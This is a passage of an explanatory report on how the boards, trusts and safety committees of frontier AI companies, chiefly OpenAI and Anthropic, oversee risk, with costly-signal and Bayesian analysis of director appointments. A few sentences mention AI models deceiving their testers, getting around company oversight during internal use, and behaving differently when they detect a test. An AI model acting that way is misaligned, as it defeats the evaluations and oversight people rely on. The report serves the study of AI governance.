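# What the boards of AI companies reveal about how well they manage risk

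## What can a board of directors do about risk?

A board of directors holds final authority over a company on behalf of its owners. It approves the company's plans, appoints its chief executive and oversees its risks, but does not manage the company from day to day. Frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) have appointed retired generals, safety researchers, a former central banker and well-known executives to their boards and oversight bodies. These appointees may change how a company handles risk, or they may do little more than change how it looks to customers, regulators and the press.

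In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors and can remove them. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that publishes corporate governance principles, says shareholders don't run the company themselves because they are too many and too varied to do it by referendum, and because managers have to decide quickly. Economists separate decision management, which means proposing and carrying out plans, from decision control, which means approving the plans and checking the results. Control belongs to the board, as *Are Prestigious Directors Mere Attractive Ornaments on the Corporate Christmas Tree?* (Khedar, Agarwal and Poshakwale, 2024), a study of British directors with royal honours, explains.

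Overseeing a company is part-time work for most directors. The executive search firm Spencer Stuart (2025) found that boards in the S&P 500, an index of large American listed firms, had an average of 10.7 directors and met 7.1 times a year. About a third of the boards met five times or fewer. Independent directors held 86% of the seats and sat on an average of 2.1 public company boards each.

### The levers

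Many American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board, unless the charter, the founding document filed with the state, gives that power to someone else. This wording lets the board leave a great deal to managers. By default, managers are responsible for testing, securing and releasing models, and directors take part only as far as they choose to or the charter requires.

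A board's strongest power is hiring and firing the chief executive, but it is poorly suited to smaller disputes. A board that only wants to delay a launch by a month gains little from replacing the chief executive, and executives know that directors will hesitate to do it.

Boards have finer control over risk through budgets and plans. The OECD's list of board functions includes strategy, annual budgets, large investments and the company's risk appetite, meaning the kinds and amounts of risk it will accept to pursue its goals. Pay also matters, because a bonus that depends on a launch date discourages safety tests that might delay the launch. For an AI company, computing power may matter as much as cash. Under the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI, boards oversee whether the people responsible for risk get enough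 staff, money, information and computing power. Signing is voluntary, and a company may show by other means that it complies with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Boards do much of their closer work in committees. In Delaware, a committee can have as few as one member and can exercise nearly all of the board's powers, though it cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that the law reserves for a shareholder vote. Few boards have a committee devoted to risk or safety. Spencer Stuart found that 11% of S&P 500 companies had a risk committee, mostly in finance, where regulation requires them, and 15% (43% in energy) had an environment, health and safety committee. Among information technology companies, only 1% had each kind, so a technology company that sets up a safety committee is unusual. Boards without these committees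 may leave risk to the audit committee or the full board, so a missing committee does not prove neglect.

Directors can also demand reports, question staff and hire outside advisers. By default, though, no director has a personal veto. On a board of eleven, six directors make a quorum and four of those six can carry a vote, so even an eminent director cannot block a decision alone. The charter can give particular directors extra votes, and a board can reserve a decision such as a model release for itself or for a committee. An outsider who wants to know whether a director can stop a launch therefore has to read the charter and the committee's mandate, not just the director's biography.

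### From an engineer's finding to a board's vote

Suppose an engineer finds, two weeks before a launch, that users can persuade a new model to help with a dangerous pathogen after it first refuses. The board's response depends on several steps, any of which can fail: the engineer has to report the problem, a manager has to pass the report on, an executive has to bring it to the directors, the directors have to understand it and vote, and the staff have to carry out the decision.

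An engineer who finds a risk may not report it if they expect to be punished for speaking up. The OECD advises boards to oversee the company's whistleblowing policy and to give staff a confidential contact, for instance at the audit committee, so that they can report a risk without going through their managers. The executive who receives the report may also have a conflict of interest, having promised the launch date. The EU's Code addresses this by assigning risk monitoring to at least one executive who does not also run research or product development.

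Outside directors typically see less than managers do, as the OECD acknowledges, and managers usually prepare what they do see. Delaware law protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers. The state's own summary of the law adds that directors should read such reports critically, but a director can hardly question a finding that was left out. One remedy is an internal audit team, which checks the company's own controls and reports straight to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that internal auditors examine release gates (the checks that a model must pass before launch), the routes by which warnings travel upwards, and the controls on anyone who wants to override a decision. The paper found little evidence that assurance at AI companies yet extended to these areas.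 Most of it covered particular model capabilities or security certificates.

Meeting schedules are another obstacle. A board that meets 7.1 times a year at even intervals meets about every 51 days, so a two-week window has roughly a one-in-four chance of including a meeting. Directors can meet by phone at short notice, but somebody has to decide that the matter deserves a call. A rule that holds the launch until the committee has seen the test results removes that discretion.

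This limits what a distinguished appointee can contribute. A biosecurity specialist on the board will understand the engineer's finding better than a retired banker would, but that expertise doesn't help if the finding stopped two levels below the board.

### Kinds of director, and the rights they hold

An independent director is a board member who is not an employee and has no material business tie to the company. Under the New York Stock Exchange's *Listed Company Manual*, the board itself must find that a director has "no material relationship" with the company, so directors judge their own colleagues. Independence removes some reasons to go along with management, but it doesn't give a director knowledge or time. Khedar and colleagues cite researchers who doubt, for that reason, that independence alone makes a director a good monitor.

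A celebrity director is someone a company appoints at least partly for their fame or prestige. The practice dates back to at least 1939, when a writer quoted by Khedar and colleagues complained that companies "dressed up" their boards "for snobbery appeal" when they had a prospectus to sell, and estimated that a third of British peers sat on at least one board.

An expert director has training or work experience in a field relevant to the risk at issue, such as security, safety engineering or finance. A director can be an expert on one risk but not another. For example, a retired general who ran a cyber command is an expert on the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but may have no expertise in judging whether the model deceives its testers. Many appointees are both famous and expert, which makes it hard to study fame and expertise separately.

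Neither type is the norm on large boards. In Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot*, current and former chief executives make up 37% of new directors, up from 30% the year before, and people from finance another 27%. The firm also argues in its 2025 index that a company facing disruption from AI may get more from a director who has led a digital transformation than from a technical expert. This advice is sensible for strategy but less useful when the company makes the hazardous technology and the board has to judge whether a test result is alarming.

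A director's influence over risk depends on two kinds of rights. Decision rights are formal powers to approve, delay or stop something, such as a model release. Information rights are formal entitlements to see documents, attend meetings or question staff. A director who has only information rights can warn, persuade or resign. Directors will tend to approve whatever management presents if they have decision rights but no information rights.

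### What good risk management looks like

Risk management quality is how well a company finds, measures, limits and responds to the harms it could cause, judged by its conduct and results. Four things make it at least partly visible.

- **Hazards found early.** Staff discover a dangerous capability in testing, before customers or criminals discover it in use.
- **Limits kept under pressure.** The company sets a threshold in advance and holds to it when a result on the wrong side threatens a launch. Rewriting the threshold that week is the telling failure.
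- **Incidents disclosed.** Signatories of the EU's Code owe the authorities a first report within two days if their model's involvement led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten for a death.
- **Warnings acted on.** Staff use the internal reporting channels, managers respond, and nobody punishes the person who raised the alarm. The Code lists all of these as signs of a healthy risk culture.

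An assessment of how well a company manages risk has to consider its conduct as well as its results, because results alone can mislead. Catastrophes are rare, so a reckless company may have a clean record for years, while a company that looks harder for smaller incidents and reports them more honestly will seem to have more of them.

A company's published safety policy is limited evidence of how its board handles risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores these policies, gave one company 90% for having a board committee that oversees risk decisions, because its policy gives the final decision to the board or its risk management committee. The same company scored 10% on external auditors and 8% on risk culture. The 90% reflects authority granted on paper, and the policy can't show whether the committee has ever turned anything down.

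### Four hypotheses

A company appoints a celebrated safety expert, and its safety record is good. At least four accounts fit those facts.

The *conduct hypothesis* is that the director changes what the company does, by asking better questions, slowing a launch or securing funding for tests. The change could also be for the worse. Khedar and colleagues list reasons why prestige might make a director a weaker monitor, such as overconfidence or loyalty to an elite circle. The *selection hypothesis* is that the company was already careful, and the appointment is evidence of that care but doesn't increase it. Outsiders can still learn from the appointment if a careless company would have found it too burdensome to make the same one. The *reputation hypothesis* is that the director only improves the company's standing. The *mixed hypothesis* allows for a combination of these effects.

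| Hypothesis | Conduct before the appointment | Conduct afterwards | Outsiders' opinion of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Good or bad | Changes, mainly where the director has rights | May or may not follow |
| Selection | Already careful | Stays the same | Rises, with good reason |
| Reputation | Good or bad | Stays the same | Rises, without good reason |
| Mixed | Often fairly careful | Changes somewhat | Rises, partly with reason |

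A company's announcement of a new director seldom shows why it chose that person. When the British retailer Currys appointed the investor Eileen Burbidge, it mentioned both her royal honour and that she would join the audit committee. Khedar and colleagues cite the appointment twice, once as a sign that firms want prestige and once as a sign that they want monitoring.

Comparing companies that have safety experts on their boards with companies that don't can mislead because of a selection effect, in which directors and outcomes are linked because certain companies attract or choose certain directors. Suppose ten careful companies have one serious incident a year each and ten careless ones have three. Safety experts join the boards of eight careful companies and only two careless ones, because they don't want to be associated with a disaster, and they change nothing. The companies with an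 expert then average 1.4 incidents a year and those without average 2.6, so the experts appear to have prevented nearly half the incidents. If experts had instead joined eight careless companies and two careful ones, perhaps because regulators were pressing the careless companies to recruit them, the averages would be reversed and the experts would appear to cause incidents.

Research on boards has trouble separating what directors do from how companies choose them. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) suggests reading many studies as evidence about both at once. An earlier survey, *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2001), found that the make-up of a board had no relation to company performance but did correlate with particular decisions, including whether to replace the chief executive.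 It also found that boards change with the chief executive's bargaining power. Tough directors may therefore be more common where the chief executive was already weak, and a dismissal credited to them might have happened anyway.

Comparing the same company before and after it appoints a director removes the effect of the company's fixed habits. In the example above, no company's incident count would change. The comparison can still mislead, because companies often recruit a respected name after a scandal, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whoever joins the board. A fair test needs a similar company that had a similar bad year and appointed nobody. Unplanned vacancies, such as those caused by a death, and appointments imposed by a regulator or court are better still, because they leave management less choice.

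The most direct evidence is a launch delay that can be traced to a director who had the right to see a test result, saw it, and objected. Boards rarely publish such evidence. When they do, it considerably strengthens the conduct hypothesis, especially if management had wanted to go ahead. If a director had neither the information nor the power to intervene, a good record afterwards must have some other cause. The mixed hypothesis is the most likely of the four, but it is also the hardest to refute because almost any finding fits it, so it explains little without an estimate of how much each part contributes.

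## Who oversees the leading AI companies, and what can they stop?

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body above the ordinary company board. At OpenAI, a charity controls the business, and a committee of the charity's board can block the release of a model. At Anthropic, a trust can elect most of the directors but has no direct power over releases. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX rely on ordinary boards, and at three of the four, founders control the votes that elect the directors.

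### OpenAI's two boards

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the PBC. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation's board, but its remit covers all of OpenAI, as the Foundation explained when it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026.

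The table below lists the directors OpenAI had when it adopted this structure in October 2025, except that it adds Christiano and leaves out Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, who resigned from the board in November 2025.

| Person | Seats | Relevant credential | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chair of both boards | Former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce | September 2026 |
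| Zico Kolter | Foundation board; chair of the SSC; PBC observer | Professor at Carnegie Mellon who studies attacks on AI models | September 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Foundation board; SSC; PBC observer | AI alignment researcher; government adviser on testing models | September 2026 |
| Paul Nakasone | Both boards; SSC | Retired general who led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command | October 2025 |
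| Adam D'Angelo | Both boards; SSC | Chief executive of Quora; former technology chief of Facebook | October 2025 |
| Nicole Seligman | Both boards; SSC | Lawyer; former general counsel of Sony | October 2025 |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Both boards | Cancer physician; former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | October 2025 |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Both boards | Infrastructure investor | October 2025 |
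| Sam Altman | Both boards | OpenAI's chief executive | October 2025 |

The SSC's three specialists know about different hazards. Kolter has researched ways to get language models to drop their safeguards. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests, and has since evaluated frontier models for the US government. Nakasone spent his career dealing with the kind of adversary that might steal a model's weights. None of the five members is a biologist, so the committee would need staff or outside advisers to judge how dangerous a model's help with a pathogen would be. Desmond-Hellmann, the only physician among the directors, is not on the committee.

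If nobody else has joined or left, seven of the Foundation's nine directors, including Altman, also sit on the PBC's board, so the Foundation's control of the business rests largely with people who already direct it. One advantage is that the Foundation's directors already know what the company is doing. But the Foundation's strongest power is to remove the PBC's directors, and most of the people who would have to use that power are PBC directors themselves.

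### What the SSC can stop

OpenAI gave the SSC a say over releases in September 2024. Executives were to brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and the committee, together with the full board, could delay a launch until the company had dealt with its concerns. A company can withdraw a power that it has granted itself, however. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring made this one harder to withdraw, because the company needed the attorneys general of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it has its charter, not to object. Attorneys general supervise charities, and these two spent about a year reviewing the plan. In October 2025 OpenAI made several commitments to them:

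- The Foundation appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission. They must leave shareholders' returns out of account.
- The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation. It can require safety measures, up to and including a halt to a release, even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The SSC's chair does not sit on the PBC's board but may attend its meetings and receive the information that its directors receive.
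- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The SSC can delay or stop a release without having to show that anyone broke a rule. Few board committees have such a specific power.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has a veto, but a launch does not require its approval. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy, a staff Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and executives decide whether to launch. In the April 2025 version, the SSC may review that decision and demand reports, and the board may reverse it. If the committee does nothing, the launch goes ahead, so it may miss the chance to object if a report is late or softened.

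It is less clear whether the SSC can stop a training run. The commitments give it oversight of model development, but they mention halting only releases. A determined committee could argue that stopping a training run is also a safety measure. If executives disagreed, the Foundation could still replace the PBC's directors, but that is too slow for an ordinary safety decision.

This gap matters because a model can do harm before its release if someone steals it or if it acts outside its limits while staff are using it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, applies to models the company has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around the company's oversight.

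### Observers without a vote

Kolter and Christiano attend the PBC's board meetings but cannot vote there. The commitments to the attorneys general require this arrangement for Kolter, apparently so that the person who leads on safety answers only to the charity. A PBC director has to weigh investors' interests in most decisions. Safety decisions are exempt, but a director who also works on revenue targets may find it hard to disregard them when making those decisions.

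OpenAI also agreed that within a year of the restructuring, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the SSC's chair, would not sit on the PBC's board. That deadline fell in late October 2026, and Christiano joined in September. The Foundation gave no reason for his observer status in its announcement, but the deadline is the most likely reason.

The two men have no vote on the PBC's board, but each has a full vote on the Foundation's board and on the SSC, which can halt a release. As observers, they also get information that a committee outside the company would otherwise lack. They cannot vote on matters that the PBC's board decides, such as budgets and executive pay. If safety teams were short of computing power, for example, Kolter could raise the matter at the PBC's board but could not vote on the budget. He would have to argue that more computing power was a safety measure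 the SSC could require.

Christiano's past and current jobs complicate his independence a little. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he will be judging former colleagues and methods he helped to invent. He also remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says that in that role he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. That removes the obvious conflict of interest, but the government can no longer use him for the work he knows best.

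### The Irish board

OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary, is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union and is responsible for complying with the EU's Code of Practice. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the subsidiary's directors, who do not appear in the table, have the formal duty to "exercise systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes. Systemic risk here includes the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

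The SSC appears only once in OpenAI's framework, in the rules for changing the framework. Staff such as the head of preparedness or the general counsel may propose changes, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI then presents material changes to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight" and publishes its reasons within 30 days. This is weaker than asking for their approval, and OpenAI does not state that either body can reject a change.

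A European regulator who wants to know whether OpenAI's board takes risk seriously should ask who the directors of its Irish subsidiary are, what information they see and whether they have ever disagreed with the parent company. Open disagreement is unlikely, because a parent company can ordinarily replace its subsidiary's directors. Nakasone's or Christiano's experience helps in Europe only if the decisions of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) bind the whole group, as its mandate suggests they do.

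The commitments to the attorneys general may also change. Fortune (2026) quoted a warning that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if its structure lowered its valuation when it first sold shares to the public. OpenAI would need their consent, so the SSC's power is safer than an internal policy would be, but it depends on who holds those two offices and how much they care about it.

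### Anthropic's directors and trustees

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation with a second body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees hold no shares in the company. Anthropic listed all seven of its directors in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, the co-founder of a data software company, resigned in May.

| Person | Position | Relevant credential | As of |
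|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Director; chief executive | AI researcher; co-founder | October 2026 |
| Daniela Amodei | Chair of the board; president | Co-founder | October 2026 |
| Yasmin Razavi | Director elected by investors | Venture capitalist | October 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Director elected by the Trust | Co-founder of Netflix | October 2026 |
| Chris Liddell | Director elected by the Trust | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | October 2026 |
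| Vas Narasimhan | Director elected by the Trust | Physician; chief executive of the drug company Novartis | October 2026 |
| Vacant | Director elected by the Trust | | October 2026 |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Trustee (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | October 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Trustee | Head of a national security think tank | October 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Trustee since July 2026 | Former chair of the Federal Reserve; Nobel laureate in economics | October 2026 |
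| Christopher Stubbs | Trustee since October 2026 | Harvard physicist; adviser to the US government on defense science | October 2026 |
| Vacant | Trustee | | October 2026 |

Several of these people know how institutions handle danger. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, in an industry that has to prove its products safe before selling them. Fontaine has worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, according to Anthropic, and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, and Anthropic expects him to contribute mainly to its research on AI and the economy. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

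None of the four trustees has made a career in AI safety research, and Dario Amodei is the only director who has. The first group of trustees, which Anthropic introduced in 2023, did include such a researcher, Christiano, who now sits on the SSC of Anthropic's main rival. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly called the current Trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". That description is fair, but the lack of safety researchers is a serious weakness only if the trustees have to judge technical evidence themselves. Their main job is to choose directors, and someone with no knowledge of machine learning can still recognize a director who will ask for the test results.

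### How the Trust elects directors

The Trust owns a single Class T share, which allows the trustees to elect a fixed number of directors and to remove them. The share pays no dividends and carries no vote on ordinary shareholder business.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees, rather than shareholders or regulators, have chosen their own successors, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic says they do this "in consultation with the company", which gives management at least a chance to object to a candidate.

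Anthropic phased in the Trust's power to choose directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), which the Trust's own lawyers wrote, the Trust would at first choose one of five directors and eventually three. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the Trust now fills four of them.

Sources disagree about whether the Trust's appointees already hold a majority. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that they did, but Kahn wrote in October that the Trust would elect a majority "eventually". *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives the best explanation. It goes through the company's charter seat by seat and finds that the Trust was entitled to four of the seven seats, but that one of the four had been empty since Kreps resigned in May. The Trust's appointees therefore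 formed a majority from April until that resignation, and on October 7 they held three of the six occupied seats. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, describes the Trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized" members, a count that includes empty seats.

The vacant board seat could change the outcome of a vote. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive broke ties, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the three directors elected by the Trust had wanted to delay a launch and the other three had wanted to go ahead, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have cast the deciding vote. If the Trust had elected a fourth director who also favored a delay, its appointees would have won by four to three. The trustees could have prevented such a tie by filling the seat,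 which they had left open for about five months.

### What the Trust can stop

The trustees cannot halt a release or a training run. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the S-1 expressly denies them authority over daily management and setting strategy. They can advise the board and executives on major risks, and they have some information rights. The company must notify them before taking certain drastic steps. loops cites the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares as examples.

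If persuasion failed, the trustees would have to remove directors and elect others who were willing to intervene. The threat of removal may influence directors over months, but it is much less useful in the two weeks before a launch. Anthropic has been open about this since 2023, when it wrote that the Trust would deal with long-range issues, such as whether the company's leaders have good reason to test models carefully instead of racing to be first.

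Anthropic's board can stop a launch, as any board can, so the Trust's influence depends on how the four directors it appointed act. They don't have to follow the Trust's instructions. Hastings or Liddell may vote with management whenever they think management is right, so the four won't necessarily all vote for caution.

As of early October, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public. The voting agreement might bind the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways, as loops pointed out. Without both documents, outsiders can't be sure how free the trustees are.

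### The founders' share and the flotation

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and its shares began trading on November 19. Before the sale closed, Anthropic planned to create a single Class F share for a company owned by its seven co-founders. The share has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder business.

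The founders wanted the extra votes because they own little of the company. Dario Amodei has about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. According to figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, each founder holds about 240 million ordinary shares, and 846.8 million shares amount to about 5% of the company. Together, the seven founders would then own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. If all seven keep their pledge to give away 80% of their holdings, they will own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the votes.

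Under the arrangement in the S-1, the new share lets the founders elect every director the Trust does not. The Trust keeps all its seats, but outside investors lose the one guaranteed seat, out of seven, that they had before the flotation. The founders who share this power include Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run the company.

The founders' share of the votes could help or harm safety. It leaves outside investors who might want faster launches with little means of pressing for them, and people who trust the founders will see that as protection for cautious decisions. But it would also protect the founders if they became less cautious, because other shareholders could not vote them out. Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from the usual requirement that a majority of directors be independent, though it may still choose to meet that standard.

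Two rules limit the founders' control. Unless most of them agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as ordinary shareholders' votes. The share also disappears if the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the Trust would then become the main power at Anthropic.

Until then, the Trust is vulnerable. Its original design let large enough supermajorities of shareholders change its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this in 2023 by saying that the Trust was an experiment and might need correcting. A Harvard law paper that Fortune covered in June 2026 treated investors' ability to terminate the Trust as its key difference from OpenAI's arrangement. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as now letting the founders and employees overrule the Trust if they act together. The flotation thus moved the power to override the trustees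 closer to the people they are supposed to check.

### A trustee becomes an executive

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the Trust in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). He left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and government relations. Anthropic said the Trust would choose his successor in its usual way.

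The Trust's claim to independence rests largely on its trustees having no financial stake in the company. They own no equity, take no share of the profits and receive pay only for their time. These rules work while a trustee is in office, but they don't cover jobs taken afterwards. Executives at technology companies usually receive shares, and Anthropic was preparing for the largest flotation on record. A trustee who hopes to become an executive has a reason to avoid quarrels with the people who might offer the job.

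Cuéllar's move is a problem because it shows current and future trustees that they can go from overseeing Anthropic to being one of its executives in about seven months. Anthropic could deal with this by making trustees wait a year or two before they join the company. There is no evidence that Cuéllar went easy on the company, his background suits the new post, and he broke no rule that applies to ordinary boards. Stock exchanges don't count a director as independent if the company employed that person within the past three years, but they let independent directors take jobs there afterwards. OpenAI has the reverse problem with Christiano, who worked at the company before he joined its board, although he had left about five years earlier.

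His departure also left the Trust with three trustees instead of five from August until Stubbs arrived in October. Anthropic was rewriting its share structure during that time, which made the period especially important for the Trust's own future.

### Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each, which gave them just over half of the votes in 2025. The board's chair, John Hennessy, is a computer scientist, and Frances Arnold, another director, won a Nobel Prize for her work on engineering enzymes. Her expertise could help the board understand biological risks, but neither she nor Hennessy specializes in AI safety.

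At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is both chair and chief executive and had about 61% of the votes in 2025. Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director that year, is a former diplomat who had worked at the National Security Council. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, and Elon Musk controls its votes. Gwynne Shotwell, its president and a director, is an engineer with long experience of launching rockets. That experience teaches respect for testing, but AI models, unlike rockets, can behave differently when they detect a test.

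Microsoft is the exception, because each share has one vote and no shareholder comes close to a majority. Its board in 2025 consisted mostly of executives and financiers. Microsoft also owned roughly 27% of OpenAI's public benefit corporation after OpenAI restructured, but it has no right to appoint the corporation's directors.

If a safety expert on the board of Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX opposed the founders on an important launch, the founders could decline to re-elect that person at the next annual meeting.

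## When is an appointment a credible signal?

A director's appointment can be informative even if the director never changes a decision. Under the selection hypothesis, the appointment is evidence that the company was already careful, provided that a careless company would have lost too much by making the same appointment. Economists call an act that meets this condition a costly signal.

### Spence's job market

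*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) develops the idea using job applicants and their education. An employer can't tell apart two kinds of applicant, one that produces 1 unit of value and one that produces 2. The employer pays people what it expects them to produce, so if both kinds are equally common, everyone earns 1.5.

In Spence's example, job applicants can buy education, which doesn't make them more productive. An amount y costs the more productive applicants y/2 and the others y. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least a threshold amount, y*, produces 2 and that everyone else produces 1. It pays them accordingly, so applicants buy either exactly y* or nothing.

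- A less productive applicant is left with 2 − y* after buying education and with 1 otherwise, and so goes without if y* is above 1.
- A more productive applicant is left with 2 − y*/2 or with 1, and so buys if y* is below 2.

Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly. At 1.5, a less productive applicant would keep only 0.5 after paying for education, while a more productive one would keep 1.25. The employer hires on this basis and finds that its belief was right, so it keeps that belief.

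Economists call this outcome separating, because good and bad applicants act differently and the employer can tell them apart. In a pooling outcome, both kinds act alike and the employer learns nothing. Spence found that pooling can last just as well. Suppose the employer pays 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education and only 1 to anyone without. Even the less productive applicants would get the education, because they would have 1.1 left after its cost. Everyone then meets the requirement, so it doesn't help the employer distinguish between applicants, but any applicant who ignored it would be worse off. A board of respected names could become a similar requirement, which companies meet because going without would look bad.

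### A veto that only one company can afford

The benefit to a company of appointing a strict director is the trust of customers, regulators, investors and recruits. The appointment distinguishes careful companies from careless ones when this trust is worth more than what a careful company gives up by making the appointment, but less than what a careless company would give up.

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. B is 10 for both companies. The careful company loses only 4 by appointing a strict director with a veto over launches, because it would have chosen to delay most of the launches that worry the director. The careless company loses 15, because the director blocks launches it wanted. Without the veto, appointing the director means little more for either company than a fee, some staff time and some awkward meetings.

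| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Strict director with a veto | 10 − 4 = 6, so it appoints | 10 − 15 = −5, so it doesn't |
| Same director, no veto | 10 − 3 = 7, so it appoints | 10 − 5 = 5, so it appoints |

In the bottom row, the careless company still finds the director more of a nuisance than the careful one does, but not enough to deter it from making the appointment. Even though the director is the same person, an outsider can't tell from the appointment which kind of company made it.

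Spence notes that if applicants could get only one unit of education or three, education would not distinguish them, because one unit is easy enough for everyone and three are too many even for the most productive. The choice of board powers can also be limited to a few widely spaced options. A company that has to choose between an adviser with no power and a director who can permanently end a research program may choose the adviser even if it is careful. A power to delay releases lies between these extremes, which makes it a more useful signal than either.

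Whether an appointment is a credible signal depends on the benefit, B, as much as on the cost. If B rises to 20, the careless company still gains 5 after the veto's cost of 15, so the two companies pool in the top row of the table as well. B is likely to be high just before a company sells shares to the public, or just after an embarrassing accident. If B falls to 2, neither company appoints anybody, so the lack of a safety director may only mean that there was little reward for caution.

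Recruiting a prestigious director also has drawbacks for the people already in charge. *Shoot for the stars?*, a study of 210 companies that went public between 2001 and 2004, describes a trade-off in which chief executives and sitting directors want the signal but worry about losing power and status to the newcomer. A dominant founder may therefore turn down a director who would benefit the company as a whole.

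Appointments at AI companies may be more credible than the signals in Spence's job market, but they are harder to check. Spence chose a market with many applicants who each appear rarely and so have no reason to build a reputation for honest signals. The leading AI companies are few and constantly in the news, and one that makes a hollow appointment may find that people trust its next one less. But Spence's employer soon learns how productive its new workers are, while people outside an AI company may wait years for comparable evidence because catastrophes are rare. Spence noted that a mistaken belief can survive because no data ever contradict it, and beliefs about the quality of a company's board seem vulnerable to this.

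### How far should an appointment move an outsider's opinion?

Few appointments distinguish careful companies from careless ones as clearly as the veto in the example. More often, careful companies are only somewhat more likely to make them. We can then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much an appointment should change our estimate that a company is careful.

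Take 100 invented companies, half of them careful. If 80% of the careful ones appoint a safety expert and 60% of the careless ones do, then 40 careful companies and 30 careless ones have an expert. A company with an expert is careful with a probability of 40/70, or about 57%. The outsider started from 50% and has learned very little. If only 10% of the careless companies appoint an expert, there are 40 careful companies with one and 5 careless ones, and the probability rises to 40/45, or about 89%. The general formula is:

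P(careful, given an appointment) = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the outsider's starting probability that the company is careful, a is the share of careful companies that make such appointments, and b is the share of careless ones that do.

The two examples have the same a, so the whole difference between them comes from b, which is how often a careless company would make the same appointment. Someone reading a distinguished biography can easily overlook b, because the natural reaction is to think that a careful company would appoint this person, as it probably would.

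The estimate after an appointment also depends on the estimate before it. Someone who thinks only 20% of companies are careful should raise that estimate to about 67% for a company that appoints an expert if 10% of careless companies do so, but only to 25% if 60% do. If a company appoints nobody, a starting estimate of 50% should fall to about 18% in the first case and 33% in the second.

### What a famous director has to lose

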